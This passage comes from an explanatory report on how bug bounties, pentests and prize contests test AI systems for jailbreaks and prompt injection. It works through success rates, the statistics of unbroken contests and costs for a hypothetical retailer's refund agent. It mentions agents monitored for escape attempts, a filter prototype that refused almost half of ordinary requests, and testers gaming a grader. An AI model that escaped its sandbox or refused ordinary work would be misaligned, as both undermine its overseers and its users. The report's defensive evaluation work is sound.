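The benchmark also showed that some successful attacks are much more informative than others. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against the weak Alibaba model worked on Opus. If the retailer is choosing between two models for its agent, it will probably learn more from a few successes against the stronger one than from hundreds against the weaker one.

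Some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the same model. The contest had judged each attack only once, so the retailer should rerun each winning attack before deciding how urgent a fix is.

### Recurring rounds and a larger bounty

Dziemian and colleagues planned to update their results every quarter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August 2026. Repeated rounds let organisers test new models soon after release. But if the scenarios also change, a lower attack success rate could mean either safer models or harder tasks. Rerunning a fixed set of old attacks in every round could help organisers to tell which.

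Reflection also entered its Beam model in Indirect Prompt Injection Black, a time-bound challenge that Reflection's report calls a three-week public bug bounty. The targets are production agent harnesses, the software that runs a model and connects it to its tools in a real product. The report gives no dates, prize pool or results. Kahn reports that the contest opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, and that Gray Swan would release new scenarios each week until 2 November. A full three weeks would take it to about 10 November. Gray Swan's *Latest News* calls the prize pool its largest ever but had no results at the start of November.

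Testing production software should give more realistic results than testing a bare model with its filters off, but it also requires better containment. Gray Swan told Kahn that it and outside testers try to break out of its simulated environments, and that it monitors the agents for signs of escape. Participants must also supervise the agents they use. Anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't is barred from this and later contests. The retailer would need a similar rule if it let testers use their own agents to attack its refund agent.

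### OpenAI's biology bounties

The early rounds of OpenAI's biology programme were also time-bound challenges. OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty* (2025) invited vetted researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, and the company used the same design for later models. Cyber Security News (2026) gives the testing dates for GPT-5.5.

| Target | Testing period | Questions | Main reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | From 29 July 2025 | 10 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
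| GPT-5 | From 16 September 2025 | 10 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | 28 April to 27 July 2026 | 5 | $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak, raised to $50,000 on 9 July |
| GPT-5.6 and later models | From July 2026, with no closing date | A predefined set, number not stated | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak |

Both 2025 rounds also offered $10,000 to the first team that answered all ten questions using several different prompts. This gave researchers a reason to continue if they could defeat the safeguards on individual questions but couldn't find one prompt that worked on all ten. OpenAI dropped this prize for GPT-5.5 and offered only smaller, discretionary awards in its place.

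OpenAI also halved the number of questions, from ten for GPT-5 to five for GPT-5.5. A prompt with an independent 80% chance of getting each answer would get all five answers about three times as often as all ten. So a success against GPT-5.5 would not necessarily show that its safeguards were weaker than those of GPT-5. OpenAI may have chosen harder questions for the later round, but outsiders cannot check because of its secrecy rules.

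A prize for the first success also puts late entrants at a disadvantage when admissions are rolling. Researchers could apply to the GPT-5.5 round until 22 June, but somebody admitted that day would have had only five of the 13 weeks left. The continuing programme mostly removes this problem, because its announcement doesn't limit the $50,000 to the first person and newcomers can start on the next model when everyone else does.

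The continuing programme keeps the set questions of a challenge but, like a bounty, has no closing date. OpenAI can use it to test each new model without recruiting again, and past applicants didn't have to reapply. The disadvantage is that the model being tested changes, so after 27 July a researcher who had spent three months on GPT-5.5 could no longer earn anything by attacking it. Results for successive models will also be hard to compare unless OpenAI records how many people attacked each one and for how long.

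### HackerOne's early playbook and the welfare of testers

Soon after the Biden administration's executive order on AI, HackerOne settled on a smaller kind of challenge. Rice and colleagues recommended 15 to 25 selected testers with varied backgrounds, working for 15 to 60 days. Most of these engagements were private. The organization that commissioned the challenge explained what its system was for and what safeguards it already had, so testers didn't have to work this out themselves.

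The testers received a fixed fee for taking part and further rewards for achieving specific safety outcomes. This is a sensible compromise because the fee pays for careful work even when it finds nothing, while the rewards give testers a reason to keep trying. Whoever commissions the challenge can also use the fee to have testers cover a neglected area, such as refund requests in Welsh.

HackerOne, which was selling the service, presents the 18 testers' 100 findings as a success. They may well have been, but HackerOne doesn't report how serious they were or how many shared a cause. Its one detailed example is a tester who quickly got past protections against generating images of a swastika.

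That example also shows why testers' welfare matters, since somebody had to keep asking for the image and then look at the results. Rice and colleagues advise commissioners to use only adults who have given explicit consent, offer regular mental health support and encourage breaks between assessments.

A bounty researcher who finds a subject upsetting can choose another, but in a challenge the commissioner sets the objectives. Prizes can make this worse by rewarding people who spend the longest with the material. The retailer should describe the content before people sign up and let them skip an objective without losing their fee. It should take the same care with the judges, who may see far more of the material than any one tester.

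Illegal content remains illegal to produce even with consent. Reflection restricted its child safety tests to text that the law permits for red teaming. A commissioner should settle such limits with a lawyer before writing the objectives.

### Artificial tasks and real attackers

The simulated tasks in a contest can be easier or harder than real attacks. In the indirect prompt injection contest, participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A thief who emails a retailer's agent would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their success rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message.

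They also found that attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts against agents using general tools and 2.5% against coding agents. They suggest one possible reason is that they based the coding tasks on transcripts of real work, which may have resembled the models' safety training. If so, a commissioner that invents its scenarios could make its agent look weaker than it is. The retailer can reduce this risk by basing its scenarios on real customer emails, with the personal details removed.

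Real attackers also have advantages that contestants lack. Participants in the agent challenge had to write their attacks by hand, but a criminal can automate theirs. OpenAI later trained an automated attacker called GPT-Red. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) reports that OpenAI ran it against GPT-5.1 on a replica of the indirect prompt injection contest. It succeeded in 84% of the scenarios. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* puts the figure for human testers at 13%.

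OpenAI ran this comparison itself and keeps GPT-Red internal, so outsiders can't easily repeat the test. Even so, the gap is large enough that nobody should treat a human contest's success rate as the most an attacker could achieve. Banning automation makes the contest fairer for participants, but the commissioner should then test with automated attacks separately.

The effort also ends when the prizes do. Gray Swan left the agent challenge open for practice after the closing date, but without prize money. If the retailer gives its agent a new tool in January, the people who attacked it in November will have little reason to come back.

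## What a result, or the absence of one, shows

Suppose the retailer's contest closes with the prize unclaimed, the consultancy's report lists no serious flaws, and the standing bounty goes three months without a valid report. These results are harder to interpret than a successful attack would have been. They are only weak evidence that the refund agent is safe until the retailer knows who was trying to break it and how hard they tried.

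Companies have treated unclaimed prizes as proof of security for decades. In the 1990s, some offered large sums to anyone who could break a firewall or a cipher. Schneier (1998) called this reasoning a fallacy in *Crypto-Gram*, a computer security newsletter, and repeated the argument in *Gimmicks Won't Protect Your Digital Assets from Being Copied* (2001), after an industry group had invited hackers to attack six schemes for protecting digital content. Security experts usually have more important work than trying for a prize they may not win, so the organiser of an unbroken contest can't tell whether anyone skilled took part.

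### Counting the failures

Medical researchers face a similar problem when nobody in a drug trial has a side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of such trials, recommends the rule of three. If none of n patients had the side effect, the upper limit on its true rate is 3/n, with 95% confidence. This is because, if each patient has a chance p of the side effect, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)^n, which is 5% when p is about 3/n and lower when p is higher. The guide also recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

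The retailer can apply this reasoning to its pentest because it knows how many trials the team ran. If the hidden email won no refund in 20 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. (The rule of three, which is slightly off for small samples, gives 15%.) If no attack succeeded in any of the 1,600 trials, the average success rate across the 80 scenarios could still be as high as about 0.2%. Neither figure covers attacks outside those scenarios. The security site Cybertzar makes a similarly modest claim for ordinary pentests: a well-scoped one can give confidence that the tested components had no common or publicly known flaws at the time.

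In a contest, the organiser can at least count the people who took part. A standing bounty is the hardest to interpret, because the retailer sees only the reports. The retailer can learn more by giving researchers test accounts and recording how many people use them and for how long.

### Anthropic's two tests

In early 2025 Anthropic reported on two large tests of a kind of safeguard it calls constitutional classifiers. Only one of the tests ended without a finding. The classifiers are filters that check what a user asks and what the model answers. Anthropic trains them on examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

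*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an invited bounty run through HackerOne. An estimated 183 participants were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and triggered the filters at least three times. Over two months, participants submitted 113 reports. None showed the model answering all ten forbidden questions, even at half the detail an unguarded model would give.

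Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the same work, also reports the results of a public demo that ran from 3 to 10 February. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had a borderline one, and the other two had not met its criteria.

| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
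|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Version focused on chemical weapons, refusal rate not stated |
| Length | Two months | Seven days |
| Entry | 405 people invited from 800 applicants | Open to the public |
| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated effort | Over 3,000 hours | About 3,700 hours |
| Questions | Ten, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Eight, on chemical weapons |
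| Feedback | For most of the programme, one retry after learning which answers had passed | Automated grading during the demo |
| Prizes | Up to $15,000 per report, depending on the number of questions answered | $10,000 for the first to pass all eight, $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak, both announced on 5 February |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One |

Several of these differences probably made the demo easier to beat. A filter that refused everything would survive any contest, and the prototype refused almost half of all requests. The demo version was presumably closer to Anthropic's updated filters, which raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A universal jailbreak also had to get answers to fewer questions in the demo, all about a single type of weapon. The choice of questions can decide the outcome by itself. In the bounty, more than 30 reports got an adequate answer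 to the easiest question, but only four got one to the hardest.

The demo's automated grader also helped attackers. Anthropic points out that a real criminal could check an answer only by trying to follow its instructions. But the bounty's participants had two months and had volunteered for long, difficult work, so the differences didn't all favor the demo's attackers.

The two tests are easy to mix up. In 2026 Anthropic wrote that one universal jailbreak had been found in "a bug bounty program", but according to the 2025 post it was found in the demo. Anyone relying on the later account might compare that success with the wrong number of participants.

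### Why the results are compatible

Suppose that all participants had the same chance of success and worked independently. None of the 183 people in the bounty found a universal jailbreak, so the upper limit on that chance is 3/183, or about 1.6%. One success among 339 participants is a rate of about 0.3%, well below that limit. If each person in the bounty had a 0.3% chance, there would be about a 58% chance that nobody found a universal jailbreak.

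Counting hours instead of people leads to the same conclusion. Sharma and colleagues estimate the bounty's effort at 4,720 hours on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. At the demo's rate of one success per 3,700 hours, that much testing would produce no success about 28% of the time.

So the two results are consistent with each other, but they don't show that the two systems were equally strong. There were so few successes that the prototype could have been several times harder to break than the demo version, or no harder.

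The closing date also affected the result. Four people succeeded soon after the fifth day, so if Anthropic had ended the demo then, it would have had a second null result. If all 339 participants had entered by that point, the upper limit on the success rate would have been about 0.9% per participant.

Anthropic's chart shows 339 people passing the first of the eight questions, so the total number of participants may leave out people who tried that question and never passed it. If it does, the true success rate per person was lower than 0.3%.

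### Who was trying

Jailbreakers don't work independently, because they read the same forums and borrow each other's ideas. If the 183 people tried variations on only 30 methods, the retailer would have evidence about 30 methods, and the upper limit would rise from 1.6% to about 10%. A participant may also be more than one person, since a team of two found the demo's universal jailbreak.

Unequal skill causes a different problem. Suppose 1 in 100 potential attackers is an expert who would certainly succeed, and everyone else would certainly fail. A random group of 183 would include no expert about 16% of the time. The 1.6% limit would then be correct for the average attacker but useless for predicting whether an expert would succeed. Bounty participants aren't a random group, either. Anthropic chose its participants partly for their ethical judgement, which is sensible but leaves out the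 people it is worried about.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a bounty on an intermediate version of Anthropic's filters. Participants sent 569,000 queries, and none of them found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to every question. Expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in the same system, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. If Anthropic had relied on the bounty alone, it would have overestimated the system's strength.

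Rewards also affect how strong an attack participants look for. Sharma and colleagues paid for an answer once it reached half the detail of an unguarded model's, and they acknowledge that participants might have found more powerful attacks with a better incentive. Participants also learned to satisfy the automated grader, for example by eliciting answers that scored points because they were very long.

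An announcement that nobody won the prize is close to worthless without an account of the effort and access behind it. The commissioner should report how many hours participants spent, how it estimated those hours, what participants knew about the system, and how much feedback they received. It should also report the best failed attempt, because readers can learn more from that than from the bare fact that nobody won. In Anthropic's bounty, nine of the 113 reports answered more than six of the ten questions when Sharma and colleagues required half the detail an unguarded model would give. When they required all of it, no report answered more than five.

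Sharma and colleagues also disclosed that one report looked like a universal jailbreak until they traced it to a mistake in the surrounding software, which let participants read a little more of an answer after the filter had flagged it. Excluding that report is fair in a test of the filter's design. The retailer couldn't exclude a similar report about its agent, because it would lose money on a fraudulent refund whichever part of the system had failed.

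Outsiders seldom have this much information. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a red-teamer from AISI says the subject is hard to follow from outside because the evidence is scattered across developers' safety reports, academic papers and social media posts that support different conclusions.

### Success per attempt

In the 2026 work, testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts against the final version of the filters. Cunningham and colleagues report one high-risk vulnerability, which they define as an attack that gets answers to more than five of eight questions at half the detail an unguarded model gives. No attack got answers to all eight. In a month's trial on ordinary traffic, this version flagged only 0.05% of queries, so refusing everything can't explain its good result.

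Testers found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts on the final version. Anthropic reports this as 0.005 vulnerabilities per thousand queries, the lowest rate of any system it has evaluated. The final version may well be the strongest, but a single success is weak evidence of that. Testers had earlier found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against filters of the original design. If the new version were as easy to break, testers would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 attempts, and would find no more than one about 12% of the time.

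Treating 1 in 198,000 as an attacker's chance of success would be a worse mistake. It would imply that someone sending 100 messages a day would need more than five years to find a vulnerability, but the person who found the vulnerability took 30 hours. Attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts are better, and they can reuse an attack that works.

The rate also depends on who else takes part. If a thousand beginners joined the test and each sent 200 hopeless messages, the number of attempts would roughly double and the rate would halve, even though the filters hadn't changed. Cunningham and colleagues reduce one form of this problem by counting only users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, which excludes people who were probably using the free access for something other than red teaming.

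Comparing two rates can be just as misleading. In a contest described in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), 9.3% of attempts succeeded against one Google model without a protective filter, and 23.8% succeeded when the organisers added one. It is more likely that different people attempted the two versions, or that the same people had improved with practice, than that the filter helped the attackers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses when such success rates can count as measurements of a system's safety.

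The time a skilled person needs to find a first success is usually more useful to a commissioner. Anthropic's testers found four attacks that got the model to answer every question despite filters of the original design, after an average of 27 hours each. They found one against the next version, and it took 100 hours. These hours are self-reported and leave out everyone who gave up, so they are only a rough guide to how long a criminal would need to find an attack.

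### People and automated attackers

If human testers find nothing, that might also mean only that nobody used the right software. Nasr and colleagues studied 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but when the researchers adapted their attacks to each one, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

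The researchers also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people used indirect prompt injections to try to make simulated agents take forbidden actions. The prizes included $200 for the shortest successful attack in each challenge and $8,000 for the overall winner. In 29 scenarios, each pairing a model with a defence, the researchers could compare the contest with an automated search, in which a language model repeatedly revised its attacks after seeing how the target responded.

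In each of the 29 scenarios, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario. A fixed attack copied from a public benchmark worked in none. Only three people attempted all the scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

The crowd's perfect score is largely due to its size. If 300 people each had a 1% chance of succeeding in a scenario, at least one of them would succeed about 95% of the time. The search was run only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would improve its results considerably. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others. The study is therefore better evidence for using many attackers than for preferring people to machines.

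In its tests against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the benchmark's standard attack never worked, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. This should worry any commissioner that relies on rerunning old tests. If the retailer reran its pentest scripts and none of the attacks worked, it would still know very little about what someone could do by adapting them.

Automated attackers have also improved since this comparison. In OpenAI's 2026 test, described earlier, GPT-Red did far better than the human contestants. UK AISI has reported that a fully automated method succeeded against Anthropic's classifiers. Over 3,700 hours of human testing had produced only one fully successful attack on them. An unclaimed prize in a contest that bans automation is therefore weak evidence that a system would resist an attacker with good software.

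### Comparing the three formats

No published study appears to have tested the same AI system with a bounty, a pentest and a time-bound challenge. Bozdemir and colleagues describe bounties, contests and red teaming as complementary, but they analysed only a contest. Claims that one format finds more than another therefore rest on tests with different targets, testers and definitions of a finding.

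A proper comparison of the three formats would be hard to run. If the commissioner fixed flaws as they were reported, each format would be tested on a different system. If it waited, it would have to leave serious flaws open until the slowest format had finished, and a standing bounty has no end date. The groups would have to keep their findings from one another. The researchers would also need a common way to count a stream of bounty reports, a pentester's table of clean results and thousands of logged contest attempts. A commissioner has little reason to pay three times for overlapping results, and a firm that sells one of the formats might not want to publish a comparison in which its format did worse.

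The retailer can make its own results more informative without a full study by including a deliberately weaker version of the agent in the contest, under another name. If participants break the weaker version 200 times and never break the real one, their failure against the real one is some evidence that it is hard to break. If they break neither, the retailer has mainly learned that its contest didn't attract capable people.

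If the retailer uses two formats on the same version of the agent, it can also use the overlap in their findings to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose the pentesters find ten flaws and contestants find eight, including four that the pentesters also found. The contestants found four of the pentesters' ten, or 40%. If their eight are also 40% of all the flaws, there are 20 in total. The two groups found 14 between them, so about six remain. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. It works only if the groups search independently and every flaw is equally easy to find. A flaw that is hard for one group to find is probably hard for the other, so more than six probably remain.

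## What each format costs

If the retailer runs both a pentest and a contest on its refund agent, the quotes will be hard to compare because they cover different work. A consultancy's fee covers testing, checking the results and writing the report. A bounty platform's fee may cover little more than a place to receive reports, in which case the retailer also pays the researchers and the people who read their reports.

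### Who pays when nobody finds a flaw

The retailer bears the risk of finding nothing in a pentest, while researchers bear most of that risk in a bounty. A challenge splits the risk because the retailer keeps an unclaimed prize but has already paid to build and run the contest.

| Format | Known in advance | Depends on events | Who loses if nobody finds a flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentest | The fee | Repairs and any extra days | The retailer |
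| Time-bound challenge | Fees to testers, most running costs, the maximum prize fund | Prizes won, appeals, model usage, repairs | The retailer loses the running costs, and testers lose most of their time |
| Bug bounty | The platform fee | Rewards, triage, repairs | Mostly researchers, though the retailer still pays for the platform and for reading false reports |

A fixed fee can still rise. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published a notice, *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* (2024), for a contract that ran from February to May 2024. The notice lists values of £107,166.82 and £160,750.23, the second 50% higher, and the department amended it in April to reflect a change in time and value. The department explained in a later notice that only one supplier could do the work. A buyer in that position has little bargaining power if the job grows.

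Some sellers of automated pentests charge only if they find a flaw. Aikido advertises a standard test of one application for $4,000 and charges nothing if it can't produce a validated finding. According to *XBOW Alternatives*, a post on CodeAnt AI's own blog, the company charges no engagement fee and bills only for exploitable flaws of high or critical severity. These terms are attractive, but they give the seller a reason to report something. If the retailer mainly wants evidence that its agent passed a list of tests, it should pay for the tests rather than for findings.

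### Costs missing from the quotes

The retailer's own staff will have to build the test copy of the agent. If two engineers spend three weeks on it at $80 an hour (both invented figures), the copy costs $19,200. The retailer can reuse the copy for a contest, so it shouldn't count the whole sum against whichever format comes first.

Working with the testers also takes staff time. PublicTechnology reports that a contract between Britain's AI Security Institute and the supplier Pattern Labs required a weekly meeting with one of the institute's researchers. An hour a week is not much time, but someone also had to read the code, data and reports that the supplier was to deliver continuously.

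Model usage costs very little in a pentest but can cost a lot in a contest. Suppose each attempt costs the organiser ten cents, another invented price. The pentest's 1,600 trials would cost $160. The 1.8 million attempts in Gray Swan's agent challenge would cost $180,000, more than the prize pool. Model developers sponsored that contest and may have supplied their models free, but a retailer that rents its model will have to pay for the attempts, so it should limit the number per account.

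Repair costs depend on the flaw, not on who found it. A check in the refund software costs money to write but almost nothing to run, while a filter around the model costs money every time a customer sends a message. When Anthropic tested an updated version of its classifiers in early 2025, the classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model, an overhead the company was trying to reduce. For a retailer that spends $100,000 a year on its model, a similar filter would add $23,700 a year, nearly half the price of the pentest below.

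### The retailer's budget

Every input in this table is invented. The totals leave out the test copy, model usage and repairs.

| | Pentest | Time-bound challenge | Bounty for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to testers | 3 people × 10 days × $1,800 = $54,000 | 20 people × $1,000 = $20,000, plus $40,000 in prizes | 30 valid findings × $2,000 = $60,000 |
| Running costs or platform fee | Within the fee | $30,000 | $40,000 |
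| Triage | Within the fee | Within the running costs | 600 reports, 900 hours × $80 = $72,000 |
| Total | $54,000 | $90,000 | $172,000 |

The bounty looks expensive partly because it lasts a year. It costs about $14,300 a month, and the pentest covers only two weeks.

Published prices are easiest to find for pentests. *Services Rate Card* (2026), a supplier's price list for British public bodies, lists AI penetration testing at £1,600 a day and conventional testing to the standards of CREST, an industry accreditation body, at £1,200. At those rates, the retailer would pay a third more because the target is an AI system. But Razorthorn Security (2024) listed AI red teaming from £950 a day, the same starting price as its other red teaming, and AI security testing at £950 to £1,250. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, 30 days would cost about $37,000 to $62,000, so the invented $54,000 is reasonable.

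Bounty prices are harder to determine. HackerOne lists its platform on Amazon's marketplace at $500,000 a year and, in a separate listing, its pentests at the same price. The figure is probably a placeholder, since HackerOne invites buyers to ask for a private offer. Vendr, a firm that helps companies negotiate software purchases, puts HackerOne's fees for a bounty with triage at $100,000 to $250,000 or more a year, and says customers commonly budget another $75,000 to $300,000 for rewards. For a mid-sized company running a private bounty on the rival platform Bugcrowd, Vendr estimates $100,000 to $300,000 a year, including rewards. Vendr's business gives it some interest in showing that prices are high and flexible.

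The European platform YesWeHack publishes more detail. Its price list for British public bodies, *Bug Bounty Program* (2025), includes a £50,000-a-year licence that allows public bounties but doesn't cover triage. If the retailer paid that (about $65,000) instead of the invented $40,000, its total would rise to $197,000. A licence with triage of up to 1,000 reports costs £95,000, or about $123,500. That would replace both the platform fee and most of the 900 hours, bringing the total to about $183,500.

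YesWeHack takes no commission on rewards and refunds unspent money. It suggests budgeting £5,000 to £25,000 for rewards in the first year of a customer's first programme. That is well below the retailer's $60,000, but the guidance is for ordinary software.

There is less evidence on what challenges cost. The $40,000 in prizes matches what Gray Swan offered in two of its contests. LRQA, which sells security testing, offers work by "a larger group of testers" at £20,000 a unit, and a buyer would need to ask what a unit includes. The $30,000 for running the contest is the least reliable figure in the table, because building realistic tasks can cost far more. In 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2024) paid £440,000 to a company its notice calls Grey Swan Security, apparently Gray Swan. The four-month contract was for hacking exercises and scenarios for measuring how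 easily attackers get around an agent's safeguards. The contract ended more than four months before the agent challenge began, so £440,000 isn't the price of that contest, but it shows what this kind of preparation can cost.

### If false reports double

Suppose the retailer receives another 600 reports during the year, none of them valid. It still has 30 valid findings and pays $60,000 in rewards, but triage now takes 1,800 hours and costs $144,000, more than twice as much as the rewards. The total cost rises from $172,000 to $244,000, and the cost per valid finding rises from about $5,700 to $8,100.

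This is plausible. A customer reviewing HackerOne on Amazon's marketplace in October 2026 complained that AI-assisted testing had produced many more reports and longer waits for triage. The starting volume is also plausible, since *Order Schedule 20 (Order Specification)*, a document for a British government triage contract, gives a figure of about 1,000 reports a year.

Outsourcing triage doesn't remove the risk. With 1,200 reports, the retailer would need YesWeHack's licence for up to 2,000 reports, which costs £170,000 instead of £95,000. The extra £75,000 (about $97,500) is more than the $72,000 it would cost to do the additional work in-house.

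The invented triage cost of $120 a report is in line with what sellers charge. YesWeHack's £95,000 licence comes to about $124 a report if the customer uses all of it. Bugcrowd's *Crowdsourced Security Platform for Pen Testing, Bug Bounty, and More* lists a managed VDP at $11,988 for 75 submissions, or $160 each. Synack charges $17,100 for an AI system to check up to 100 results from vulnerability scanners, or $171 each, so automating the work doesn't necessarily make it cheaper.

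The estimate of 900 hours may be too high, however. In describing its service, YesWeHack (2025) cites a customer that saved four hours of staff time per validated report. At that rate, 30 findings would come to 120 hours. A seller will choose a flattering customer, but this one presumably received far fewer bad reports for each good one than the retailer in this example.

Requiring conversation IDs would do more to control the cost. If all 600 extra reports described conversations that never happened, rejecting them at a minute each would take ten hours and cost $800. Reports of real but unimportant conversations would take longer to reject.

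A higher share of valid reports can also raise the total cost. If 15% of the original 600 reports were valid, roughly the share curl saw in 2026, the retailer would owe rewards for 90 findings and spend $292,000 in total. That is a good price at about $3,200 per finding, but the finance department may still object to the total. The retailer should decide before it opens the bounty what it will do when the reward budget runs out.

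### Cost per success and cost per hour

Red teaming through published contests seems very cheap. Gray Swan's agent challenge paid $171,800 for more than 60,000 successful attacks, or at most about $2.90 each. Anthropic's public demo paid $55,000 for about 3,700 hours of work, or about $15 an hour.

The $2.90 figure covers only prizes, and it counts the same trick again each time it worked on another model or objective. The prize money comes to about $37 for each of the 4,700 attacks kept for the benchmark in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, or about $3,900 for each of the 44 objectives. None of these figures is the price of a useful finding, because nobody counted how many different weaknesses the attacks revealed or how many a developer could fix.

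Cost per success also falls when the agents are easier to break. Because the prize pool was fixed, agents that failed twice as often would have halved the cost per success, while a nearly unbreakable agent would have made the contest look like very poor value. A commissioner that judged its contests by this measure would get the best results by testing its weakest systems.

The hourly figure for the demo has a different flaw, since Anthropic paid only the four winners and hardly any of those hours earned money. If each winner had spent 40 hours, 160 of the 3,700 hours would have earned an average of about $344 each, and the other 96% would have been unpaid. People also didn't join for $55,000, since Anthropic offered no prizes at first and added $25,000 of that sum after the demo ended.

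At the consultancy's rate of $1,800 for an eight-hour day, or $225 an hour, 3,700 hours would cost $832,500. This overstates the value of the work Anthropic received, because many participants were surely less skilled than a consultant. Even so, a contest's hourly cost is a poor guide for planning a pentest. Some participants were enjoying themselves, and people who give an evening to a famous company's puzzle may not do the same for a retailer's returns department.

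### What a prize is worth to an expert

The top reward in Anthropic's earlier invited bounty was $15,000. At a 1.6% chance of success, the upper limit calculated above, the expected return is $240. The 183 active participants worked at least 3,000 hours in total, or about 16 hours each, so an average participant could expect about $15 an hour. With the researchers' central estimate of 4,720 hours, the hourly return is about $9.

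Even these figures are optimistic about the top reward, because the true chance of winning it may have been far below the limit. Smaller payments for partial success would raise expected earnings somewhat. But an expert isn't an average participant, so they should consider their own chances. Sixteen hours at $225 an hour is worth $3,600. An expert who could sell that time would need a 24% chance of winning $15,000 to expect the same amount, and a higher chance if they disliked the risk of earning nothing.

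A prize on its own therefore attracts people who already have a promising method, people with time to spare, and people who want something other than money. A prize is a cheap way to reach the first group, which is valuable. The retailer is less likely to attract an expert who would have to develop a method from scratch.

At the market rate of $225 an hour, the retailer's $1,000 fee covers less than four and a half hours of each tester's time. The $40,000 in prizes adds an average of $2,000 per tester, which brings the total to about 13 hours each. Paying all 20 experts that rate for a 40-hour week would cost $180,000, twice the budget for the whole challenge. The retailer could instead hire six of them for a week each, getting 30 days of work for $54,000, but that would effectively be a penetration test.

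*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a university study, is a more realistic guide to what professionals accept. It paid each of ten professionals a flat $2,000, whatever they found, and asked for at least ten hours' work, which comes to up to $200 an hour. A retailer that needs a rare skill, such as testing in Welsh or knowledge of payment fraud, should expect to pay on similar terms and treat any prize as an extra.

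### Whether automation lowers the price

The same study, by researchers at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Gray Swan, compared those professionals with AI agents. All of them attacked a university's computer science network of about 8,000 machines, not an AI system. The researchers built an agent called ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model sends other models to investigate several leads at once, and ran two versions of it.

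| | Cheaper version | Dearer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of model usage for 16 hours | $291 | $944 |
| Cost per hour | $18 | $59 |
| Reports submitted in the first ten hours | 11 | 11 |
| Share valid | 55% | 82% |
| Professionals it outscored | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for the agent with $60 for a professional, but the agent that beat nine of the ten people cost $59 an hour. The $60 is an average salary divided by working hours, not what a client pays. The British rate card's £1,200 a day for conventional testing comes to about $195 an hour, close to the $200 the researchers paid. The $59 agent costs less than a third of either rate.

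The agent's cost figure also leaves out supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, and someone from the university's IT department monitored the network. If each of them cost $80 an hour, the more expensive agent would cost $219 an hour with supervision, more than a human professional. A commercial service might need less supervision, although the retailer has good reason to be cautious about letting an autonomous attacker near its payment system.

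False alarms cost money too. Five of the cheaper agent's 11 reports were wrong. In one kind of error, ARTEMIS reported a successful login with a default password when the server had only sent it back to the login page. It also missed a serious flaw that 80% of the professionals found, because it had trouble using graphical screens. But it broke into an old server that people gave up on when their browsers wouldn't load the page. The study tested only ten professionals and gave them far less time than a normal pentest allows, so it can't show whether the agent or the professionals are better value. It does suggest that automation will probably change the price of ordinary network testing.

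XBOW launched an automated pentest from $4,000 and claimed in a press release that traditional ones often cost $10,000 to $35,000 or more. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* puts a traditional pentest at $50,000 to $150,000, while Bugcrowd lists a standard test of one simple web application at $5,000. How much a $4,000 test saves therefore depends on which traditional test it replaces.

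Automated testing can also make costs less predictable. XBOW's marketplace listing is for a non-refundable $50,000 package of credits, which customers use up as they test. Forrester says reports of AI subscription budgets running out in a single day are common. It advises companies to plan for both pentests and automated tools until at least the 2027 financial year.

The saving is likely to be smaller for the refund agent than for the university's network, because people still have to judge insults and false promises. XBOW's product covers web applications and the interfaces between programs, which would include the refund software. If the retailer buys a $4,000 automated test of that software, and this saves each of its three human testers two days, it avoids $10,800 in fees. The net saving is $6,800, about 13% of the price of the pentest. The retailer might do better to keep the testers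 for the full ten days and have them use the saved time to try to talk the agent into a refund.

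## Fitting an engagement into an existing disclosure or bounty programme

Suppose the retailer has a VDP and a security bounty for its website and payment software, and wrote the rules for both before it had an agent. This is common, since only 18% of the AI vendors that Piao and colleagues studied mentioned AI flaws in their policies. People will report problems with the agent anyway, through whichever form they find first. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure rules, advises programmes to decide how they will handle AI findings before the volume of reports forces them to.

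### What each format changes

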